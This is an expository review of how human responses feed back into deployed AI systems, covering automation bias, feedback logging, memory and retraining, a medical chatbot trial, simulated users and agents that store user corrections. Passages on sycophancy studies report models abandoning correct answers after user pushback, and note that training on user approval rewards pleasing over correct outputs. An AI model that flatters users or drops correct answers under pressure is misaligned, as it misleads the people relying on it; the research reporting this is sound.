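# Feedback loops between human responses and later AI behaviour in deployed collaborative systems

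## How a person's response reaches a model's later behaviour

In a feedback loop between a person and an AI model, the model's output changes what the person does, which in turn changes the model's later output. Such loops can form wherever people work with a deployed system, as when a doctor accepts or dismisses a suggested diagnosis, a programmer rewrites a suggested line of code, or a chatbot user presses thumbs-down. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop on online platforms. A recommender system (software that suggests products, posts or routes) is trained on users' choices, its suggestions influence their next choices, and it is then retrained on those choices. People and technology have always shaped each other, but according to the paper, AI does it faster and leaves a detailed trace, because platforms log both the suggestion and the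 choice and can retrain with little human oversight.

Coupling, the looser term, means that one side's behaviour depends in any way on what the other side did earlier. A feedback loop needs coupling in both directions.

### The four links

In every loop, the model produces an output, a person responds, the response is recorded, and the system changes as a result. For example, a translation system produces a draft, and a translator keeps it, edits it or throws it away. The software saves the draft beside the final text. Later the vendor trains a new version on those saved pairs, and the translator starts to receive different drafts. If the vendor never saves the edits, the loop is open, meaning that the drafts still affect the translator but the translator's response has no effect on later drafts.

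A person can respond to a system's output by accepting, ignoring, correcting or overriding it. A correction is a statement or edit that shows what the system should have produced. An override is a decision to act against the system's recommendation or to replace its action. Reliance is also a form of response. It is how readily a person acts on an output without checking it, and it tends to grow when the system has been right for a while.

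Relying too much on a system can take the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output even when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of this bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,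 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of the difference must come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Because the experiment used no working AI system, its results show how people treat advice they believe comes from a machine, but reveal little about any particular product.

People can tell good suggestions from bad ones, but not very well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 items where the model's confidence was low. Participants who saw the model's two leading answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, is the only psychological bias the European Union's AI Act names. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers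 to "remain aware" of it.

A response can have a lasting effect only if a system stores it, and a good deal of information is lost at this step. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. Most used thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, often followed by a list of preset complaints or a text box. The products nearly always invited criticism but invited praise much less often. When the researchers watched 13 eBay users try a prototype, the users disagreed about what a thumb referred to. Some took it as a verdict on the text just generated and others as a verdict on the whole feature, so a database that stores only the thumb does not record which one a user meant.

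Most people never press the rating buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Their next messages contained feedback more often. An automated classifier detected a reaction to the previous answer in about 8% of turns, with roughly seven complaints for every compliment. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier agreed with the researchers 75% of the time. Nam and colleagues warn that these reactions show how the user perceived the answer, and that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. The same warning applies to ratings.

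It is also unclear how a company should use such messages once it has them. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to improve models with the content of users' follow-up complaints. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### Three routes of change

A recorded response can alter a system's later behaviour through the text of the current conversation, stored memory, or retrained weights. These routes differ greatly in speed and reach.

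| Route | How long the change takes | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the current conversation | None; it affects the next reply | Until the conversation ends, or earlier if the text drops out | One user |
| Stored memory | Often in time for the next conversation, sometimes longer | Until the user or the system changes or deletes it | Usually one account |
| Retrained weights | Hours to months, depending on how often the provider trains and releases | Until the provider replaces or withdraws that version | Everyone who uses that version |

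**Conversation text.** A language model produces each reply from the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to "working memory" and distinguishes from training data. Each message and reply joins that text, so a correction in the user's third message becomes part of the input for later replies, although the model itself has not changed. A new conversation starts without the correction. It can also disappear during the same conversation, because the window has a maximum size. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text first, and others replace early turns with a summary, which may omit the correction.

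*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much one line of user disagreement changes the verdicts of eleven commercial models. Each model first gave a verdict on each of 240 short moral stories. The researchers then added a line in which the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, and asked for the verdict again. To isolate the line's effect, they also replayed the same transcript with only that line deleted. The line raised the rate of changed verdicts by 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 25.5 for Claude Sonnet 5, but had no effect on Claude Opus 5. Models also differed in which kind of pushback affected them. A milder line that questioned the verdict without offering another raised the rate by only 4.7 points for GPT-5 mini, but by 21.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

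The moral stories have no agreed right answer, so these figures measure changes in answers, not errors. On arithmetic problems, which do have right answers, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any working. Whether the same user objection corrects an answer or makes it wrong can therefore depend on the model.

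**Stored memory.** Some products keep information between conversations and supply it to the model when it seems relevant. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which the system wrote mainly when the user gave a strong cue such as "remember". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that compiles memories from many past chats, and in June 2026 began releasing a version that also revises them as time passes. For example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that the user went.

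Stored memory preserves a user's corrections, but also any mistakes. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can edit or delete what the system has stored, but deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and updates take time to spread. The effect stays within one account, except that OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user has switched that setting off.

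A person's response can affect a model's later behaviour through retraining, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The change affects everyone who receives the new version, including people who never gave feedback. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, and excludes business customers' content by default. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, however, OpenAI may train on that entire conversation. Anthropic stores the whole related conversation when a user rates a reply.

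Preference training, the usual way to turn ratings into behaviour, makes outputs that people rated well more likely and outputs that they rated badly less likely. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how people's selections, rankings and ratings become structured data that developers use to tune the model. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, each output receives a number, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise it. If the reward rises whenever users approve, training will favour outputs that users approve of, whether or not they are correct.

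A checkpoint is a saved version of a model's weights. A company can deploy it, or go back to an earlier one if the new version behaves badly. To choose between two versions, companies often run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign each user to one of the versions and compare the results. Random assignment lets them attribute the difference in results to the version. But a two-week test cannot show what happens when users' changed habits enter the training data months later.

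Researchers outside the companies have trouble observing this slower cycle. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that the available data typically show what users chose but not what the system had recommended, and that outsiders don't know how often platforms retrain their models. Much of the work on repeated retraining is therefore theoretical. This includes the study of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the reality they describe and so change the data for later training. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews this literature.

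### The independence assumption

Separate evaluation tests the model and the person individually and infers from the results how they will do together. Joint evaluation tests them while they work together, over one or more rounds. Separate evaluation takes fewer resources, but it relies on the independence assumption, which is that people's decisions do not depend on earlier AI outputs and that AI outputs do not depend on earlier human feedback. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, criticise research on attacks against AI systems for assuming both.

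Suppose a model errs on 20% of cases, and a human checker, tested alone, misses 10% of errors. If the two rates are independent, 2% of cases go wrong (0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02). Now suppose the checker has worked with the model for some time, has come to rely on it, and misses half of its errors. Now 10% of cases go wrong (0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10). The model is no worse than before, and the checker may be just as skilled, still missing only 10% of errors when tested without the model.

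In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring how independent checks are by dividing the number of errors that get through by the number expected if the checks were independent. A ratio of 1 means independence; in the example it is 5. Ghanem mainly discusses AI systems that check software written by other AI systems, but the argument also applies to people, because someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it.

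Multiplying the rates can mislead even if the checker never sees the model's verdict, because some cases are hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for radiologists with software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. For two parties that examine the same case separately,

P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(person fails) + covariance,

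where the covariance measures how far the two chances of failure rise and fall together from case to case. Say that half of all cases are hard. The model errs on 35% of the hard ones and 5% of the easy ones, and the checker misses 18% of errors in hard cases and 2% in easy ones. The averages are still 20% and 10%, but 3.2% of cases now go wrong instead of 2%.

Strigini and colleagues also doubted that a radiologist with the software's marks in view reads the film as she would without them. They therefore set out a second formula, which gives the person two failure rates:

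P(person fails) = P(person fails | machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(person fails | machine fails) × P(machine fails).

The vertical bar means "given that". Testing the person alone cannot give these two rates if the machine's output changes how the person works.

Members of the same group later measured the effect. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had 20 readers judge 60 sets of mammograms with the software's marks and 19 others judge the same sets without them. Thirty sets showed cancer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many that the software missed. For cancers with no marks, readers with the software made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. The researchers suspect that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance,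 although nobody had designed the tool for that use.

The size of that gap is less certain than its direction. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, although earlier evaluations had found that it detected around 90%. Six of the cancers may have been invisible on film. The difference was still large without those six, at 33% and 54%.

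Once the checker's decisions become training data, the model's later outputs depend on human feedback. In 100 cases from the earlier example, an independent checker who approves every correct output and misses 10% of errors approves 80 correct outputs and 2 wrong ones, so about 2.4% of the approved outputs are wrong. If a reliant checker misses half of the errors, 10 wrong outputs are approved and the share rises to about 11%. If the provider trains the next version on approved outputs, those errors enter the training data as examples of good work. The errors that the checker catches could counteract this if the system records the corrections, but the reliant checker catches only 10, compared with 18 for the independent one. With either checker, the 20% error rate from the original test applies to the version used before retraining.

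The cases below begin with the shortest loop, a single conversation between a chatbot and a person with a medical problem. Longer loops follow, first those that use stored corrections and then those in which companies repeatedly retrain models on people's responses. The last cases cover deliberate interference, where someone tries to mislead the person or feed the model false ratings.

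## Medical chatbots tested alone and with users

In a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults reported using AI chatbots for health information in the past year. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. Such a conversation is a short feedback loop. The user describes a symptom, the model's reply depends on that description, and the user's next message depends on the reply. By the end, the user has decided whether to call an ambulance, book an appointment or stay at home. In a new chat, the user's messages are usually the only information the model has about the user.

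Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the same chatbots on the same cases, alone and with users. Their trial therefore shows directly how well testing a chatbot alone predicts the results of testing it with users.

### The trial and its scores

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that might explain each set of symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists into an answer key. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work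 out what mattered.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used one chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers counted a list of conditions as correct if at least one was in the key.

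To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. The table shows these results beside the participants' results. The control group's 47% comes from a report by The Decoder, a technology news site.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
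| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from people with a chatbot |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags". The chatbots made no detectable difference to which level of care participants chose. About 43% of all participants' choices of care were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

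Based on the separate scores, one would expect far fewer failures. Suppose that a model fails to name a relevant condition in 5% of cases and a person with a search engine fails in 53%. If these failures were independent, both would fail in fewer than 3% of cases (0.05 × 0.53 = 0.027). Some cases may be hard for both, which Strigini and colleagues captured with their covariance term. But even then, both can fail in at most 5% of cases, because the model alone fails in only 5%. The chatbot users failed in more than 65%. Cases that are hard for both cannot explain this difference, so the models, the people or both must have performed differently when working together.

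Part of the difference may come from the scoring. One matching condition was enough, so longer lists were more likely to be marked correct. Chatbot users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave longer lists when tested alone would have had an advantage. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, because people in both groups answered the same questions.

### What went missing in the conversations

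The chatbots often did not mention a relevant condition to the user. GPT-4o mentioned one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, these omissions accounted for about 26 percentage points of the drop from 95%. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16, either unprompted or because the model asked. Doctors deal with this problem by interviewing patients, who may not know which symptoms are important.

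Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants given the same scenario, a stroke in which blood floods the space around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised seeking immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, told Science News that nobody knows why such subtle changes had such a large effect.

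More conversation did not always help. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model's first reply was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the user supplied more details. In two others, it responded to a single term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", instead of the main problem. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. Others noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which re-rated some of the trial's conversations, found that the models' weaknesses in structuring a conversation and responding sensitively were more apparent in longer ones.

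Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have scored about 34%, so users could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

This failure differs from automation bias, because these users often dropped correct suggestions. The transcripts suggest that they judged the advice in very different ways. Two participants treated the chatbot much like a person when they explained their decisions, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another appears to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. The form of a reply can also hide good advice. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a user who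 writes only "I feel dizzy". The user's best next step is to answer a question about the symptom, but the model's reply mixes home remedies, emergency warnings and questions, and puts the questions last.

The researchers read only 30 of 1,800 conversations, so the transcripts show what kinds of failure occurred but only roughly how common each was.

### Why benchmarks and simulated users missed the gap

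Developers usually measure a model's medical knowledge with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Bean and colleagues used MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and selected 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly passed, scoring above 60%. In several cases a model scored more than 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so the benchmark was a poor guide to which scenarios would go badly with real users.

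*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the cause the "preformulation gap". In a benchmark question, someone has already selected the important facts of the case and stated them clearly. In a clinic, this happens during the interview with the patient. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of whether a chatbot can turn a patient's vague first account into a usable description.

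Using a language model to simulate the user seems to be an inexpensive way around this problem. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They gave it the scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots in plain language. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

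The simulation's overall scores were too high, and it was also poor at showing which scenarios caused real participants trouble. The researchers plotted the real participants' scores on each scenario against those of the simulated patients. A slope of 1 would mean that a rise in the simulated score went with an equal rise in the real one. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for relevant conditions, which is effectively no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, so a modest relationship remains possible. The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

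*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. In the study, 451 people carried out 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with an AI agent that researchers normally test with simulated customers, and 31 language models played the same role. The models tended to give all their information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tried another approach where a person might have objected. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users.

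These conversations were not medical, but the same behaviour in simulated patients would hide much of what went wrong in the medical trial. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its context window, and if it passes on the important symptoms at once, the chatbot never has to ask for them. It also interprets the chatbot's replies as a language model does. A real user's next message depends on how they understood the last reply and whether they believed it, and the simulation has to reproduce this dependence.

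*VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients less clear and found that the accuracy of Meditron-70B, a medical language model, fell from 78.4% to 62.8%, while a smaller model lost 22.4 points. Such simulations imitate how information gets lost on its way to the model, but not the larger loss in the trial with real people, which occurred after a correct suggestion appeared on the user's screen.

### Newer systems and trials

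GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are now old models. Bean and colleagues expected newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit. When given the full scenario, the old models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure only slightly. Changing how the chatbot conducts the conversation might help users more.

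The largest test of that idea is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers in which 13,917 users of the Fitbit app discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. In 517 cases where the user had also received a diagnosis from a health professional, doctors judged whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that followed the standard questions doctors learn and versions that chose their own.

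All five versions used the same model, so its medical knowledge cannot explain the improvement. Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, although the doctors could not ask their own questions. The users' self-reported diagnoses may sometimes have been wrong. More importantly for the comparison with Bean and colleagues, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses and did not test what users concluded from it.

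*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), also from Google, found a similar advantage for structured conversations. The researchers randomly assigned 802 US adults to prepare for a medical appointment with either a chatbot that followed a set workflow or one with minimal instructions, both built on the same model. Participants rated the structured chatbot higher, and so did clinicians who did not know which version they were rating. But the two groups' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a company that adjusted such a chatbot to please patients could not assume that clinicians would also find it better.

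Some joint evaluations have found that people make better decisions with AI. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students may have benefited because they know more than the general public about which findings matter and which suggestions fit them, but the trial also used different cases, so this explanation is uncertain. Medical training does not guarantee a good result, since earlier studies cited by Bean and colleagues found that doctors with AI advice did worse than the AI alone.

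There is also some encouraging evidence about patients. Xi (2026), in the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues in which an AI symptom-assessment platform made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care. However, this was a dedicated platform rather than a general chatbot.

Tests with simulated patients suggest that the models themselves have improved. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that the most advanced systems reliably directed clear emergencies to urgent care but still fell short on triage, which involves deciding how soon a patient needs care and what kind. Real patients may well be harder to help than simulated ones.

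A much larger trial has compared laypeople using newer models with laypeople using a search engine. According to the registry entry for Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases and answered once without help, then again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. Bean and colleagues collected only final answers, but this design lets researchers count both the wrong answers that participants corrected after using a chatbot and the right answers that they changed to wrong ones. The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

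The Google studies provide good evidence that a chatbot can get more information from its users by asking questions. They do not show that members of the public then choose the right level of care more often. In the 2024 experiment, chatbot users did no better at this than the control group.

### Longer use and updated models

Participants in that experiment discussed at most two invented illnesses and never found out what would have happened if they had followed the advice, so they had little chance to learn what information the chatbot needed or how often it was right. Over several weeks, a user might learn to describe symptoms more fully, and the gap would shrink. The same user might also stop checking the advice after a run of good answers, or ignore it after one bad mistake. If the chatbot keeps information between conversations, an early error about the user's health could affect later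 ones too.

Researchers have begun to study use over longer periods. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they used chatbots around real medical visits. Because the group was small, mostly young women, and all had used such models before, the study can't show how reliance changes in the general public. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers recommendations for experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly. Mahdi also plans to study conversations with AI over time.

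Updating the model creates a further problem because users keep habits they formed with the old version. Someone whose chatbot always asked follow-up questions may have learned to write short messages, and will then give too little information to a new version that asks fewer questions, even if that version scores higher when tested alone. Pre-launch tests can miss changes that matter to users, as OpenAI's did with a ChatGPT update in 2025. To measure the effect of old habits, a company would have to repeat the joint test with people who had used the previous version for some time, since newly recruited participants would not have those habits.

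## Agents that keep a user's corrections

An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks such as editing code or booking travel. Someone who works with an agent every day may have to make the same correction repeatedly if the agent loses it at the end of each conversation. This loss hardly matters to someone with a single question about a symptom.

Three systems from 2026 make users' corrections last. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns corrections into written rules and checks the agent's work against them. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that also stores text, but tries to work out what the user wanted and why. Both leave the model's weights unchanged. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead describes training the model on users' follow-up messages, so the correction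 ends up in the weights.

### TellOnce: corrections as checked rules

Storing a correction does not ensure that an agent will follow it. To measure how well agents follow stored corrections, Zhou and colleagues took 32 long transcripts from one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases of a correction paired with behaviour that violated it. From these they built 19 test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files. The task descriptions left out the user's preferences. The agents instead received preferences drawn only from the other 123 cases, presented in different forms.

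| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 31.6% |
| Up to five notes retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as plain text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as plain text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a stated scope and checks | 70.1% |

Each figure is an average over six models on the same 29 checks, so the difference between 54.0% and 70.1% amounts to fewer than five checks per model. With Mem0, agents violated 57.5% of the applicable preferences. Some agents broke a rule even after retrieving the right note or repeating the rule in their plan. All the checks come from one user, so the percentages do not measure how often agents ignore people's corrections in general.

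When a user complains, "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping," TellOnce first uses a language model to check whether the message might contain something to learn. If so, the system uses the recent conversation to identify what the complaint refers to, then determines whether the requirement should last and where it applies. It treats "Refactor this file" as only a task, but "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project. If the scope remains unclear, the system stores no active rule.

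The system then compares the requirement with the rules it already has. It may reuse, revise or replace one of them, attach an exception, or add a new rule. Every change needs support in the user's own words, and the system removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.

Next, the system prepares a check for the rule. A program can test a simple requirement such as a word limit, while a language model judges requirements that need interpretation. Before using a check, the system writes three to nine example cases, and a separate model call labels them without seeing the expected answers. If any label differs from the expected answer, the system rejects the check and tries to revise it. If a rule is clear but has no reliable check, it stays in the library as advice.

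In later tasks, the agent sees the rules that seem relevant, along with a reminder that the user's current instructions come first. TellOnce can check a proposed action, a finished file or a draft reply. For the debug files, it would inspect the workspace before the agent finishes. When it finds a violation, it can block the action or request a revision, up to three times per user message. The agent can appeal a judgment, but a successful appeal does not change the stored rule.

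Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process on two sets of tasks with three simulated users, who corrected the agent during a learning phase and then gave no more feedback. On new tasks from the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna violated at least one preference in 99.8% of questions without memory, 73.6% with the best competing memory system and 34.7% with TellOnce. Claude Haiku 4.5 still had a rate of 68.8% with TellOnce. On travel-planning tasks, the rate with TellOnce was between 12.6% and 14.5% for all three models tested. The agents' task scores changed little.

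Some of the improvement came from TellOnce's checks. When GPT-5.6 Luna received the same stored rules as plain text, without the checks, its violation rate on ClawArena was 49.8% instead of 34.7%.

Errors can occur at each step. In a separate test with 120 lasting instructions, the system stored 113, and two AI judges agreed that it had captured the meaning, scope and conditions of 105. The system also became worse at finding the right rules as the library grew. It selected 93.3% of the relevant rules when the library held 47 rules, but 80.0% when it held 497. About three in ten of the rules it selected from the larger library were irrelevant.

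### LiveAsset: working out what the user wanted

Users often point out a problem without stating what they want instead. Liu and colleagues found this in 135 (41%) of 331 corrective or clarifying messages from real coding sessions. In such cases, a system that stores only the user's words would have little information about what the user wants.

LiveAsset compares the results before and after a user's correction. From the correction and both results, it writes an explanation of what the user wanted and why, a list of requirements it can check, and a list of facts with quotations from the user. In one example, a user wants a script for a hair styler review and asks how the product helps on busy mornings. LiveAsset stores a requirement to explain how the product fits into the user's routine. The user then objects to a claim about time saved because they had never timed it. LiveAsset adds a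 requirement to leave a placeholder when the time is unknown, and keeps the earlier requirement because the new correction does not contradict it.

The system stores related requirements under a description of the situation, in this case a product review based on the user's own experience. When a new request resembles that situation, the agent receives all of those requirements, and a checker compares its draft with them before the user sees it. If the agent again writes that the styler saves ten minutes, the checker sends back an instruction to use the placeholder and a list of the requirements the draft already meets, so that the agent can keep meeting them when it revises.

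In the tests, simulated users taught the agent through several rounds of feedback. On three benchmarks, the agent then repeated the original task from the beginning, and the researchers measured how many of the users' earlier requirements it met. On *π*-Bench, which consists of research and reporting tasks, GPT-6 Luna scored 92.5% with LiveAsset and 73.8% with TellOnce. It scored 80.1% when given only the full record of the earlier conversations, and 21.8% with no record.

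TellOnce is built to discard instructions that concern only one task, so repeating the same task puts it at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier version of the TellOnce paper, *Getting Better at Working With You*, so their comparison may not hold for the current design.

Two other benchmarks tested whether the lessons helped with different but related tasks, and the advantage was less consistent on these. On PAST-Bench, which includes note-sharing and helpdesk work, LiveAsset scored 95.6% with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 93.3% for the full record. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, LiveAsset scored 86.6%, compared with 95.7% for the full record, apparently because condensing the conversations into requirements removed useful information.

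LiveAsset's checker also misses errors. In 40 further runs on *π*-Bench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, four results passed the checker despite leaving a requirement unmet, compared with 19 with TellOnce.

### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that a model can often improve its answer after reading the user's complaint. They train the model to behave as if it had known about the complaint in advance. This method can learn from bad replies too, whereas retraining on accepted suggestions can only use replies that users liked.

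The method goes through the original reply one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token, it asks how likely the model was to produce it, and how likely the same model would have been to produce it if the user's follow-up had already been in the prompt. The training signal is the logarithm of the ratio:

signal = log( P(token | conversation, follow-up, reply so far) / P(token | conversation, reply so far) )

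A positive signal means that the follow-up makes the token likelier, and training then raises its probability. A negative signal lowers it.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.80, which rises to 0.88 once the complaint is in the prompt. The signal is log(0.88/0.80), or about +0.10, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely. Suppose also that the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.03 because the model would probably stop after "YES" when the complaint is in the prompt. The signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3.0, which strongly discourages continuing. The later words may receive a weaker signal, because once the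 comma is there, "water" could be a natural next word even with the complaint in the prompt.

Nobody has to rate the reply or write a better one. If the user changes the subject, the follow-up barely alters the probabilities, and the signal stays close to zero.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained four open models on about 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained signs of feedback. The replies in those conversations came from larger models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The table shows three of the results for Qwen3-8B, including one from training on randomly chosen conversations.

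| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval 2.0 (quality of replies, judged by AI) | IFEval (following instructions) | ArenaHard-v2 (maths and coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
| After conversations with feedback | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| After random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |

The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. When the researchers trained it only to imitate the logged replies, its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9, so the useful information must have come from the follow-up messages. The gains are mostly modest, but they are more encouraging than those of Liu, Zhang and Choi, who found that using follow-up complaints helped only on short questions.

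The quality of the signal depends on how the model reacts to the complaint, and models can react badly when the complaint is mistaken. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that a chemistry model, when told it was wrong, abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. If a model gives up a correct answer whenever a user objects, the method will teach it to avoid that answer even before anyone objects.

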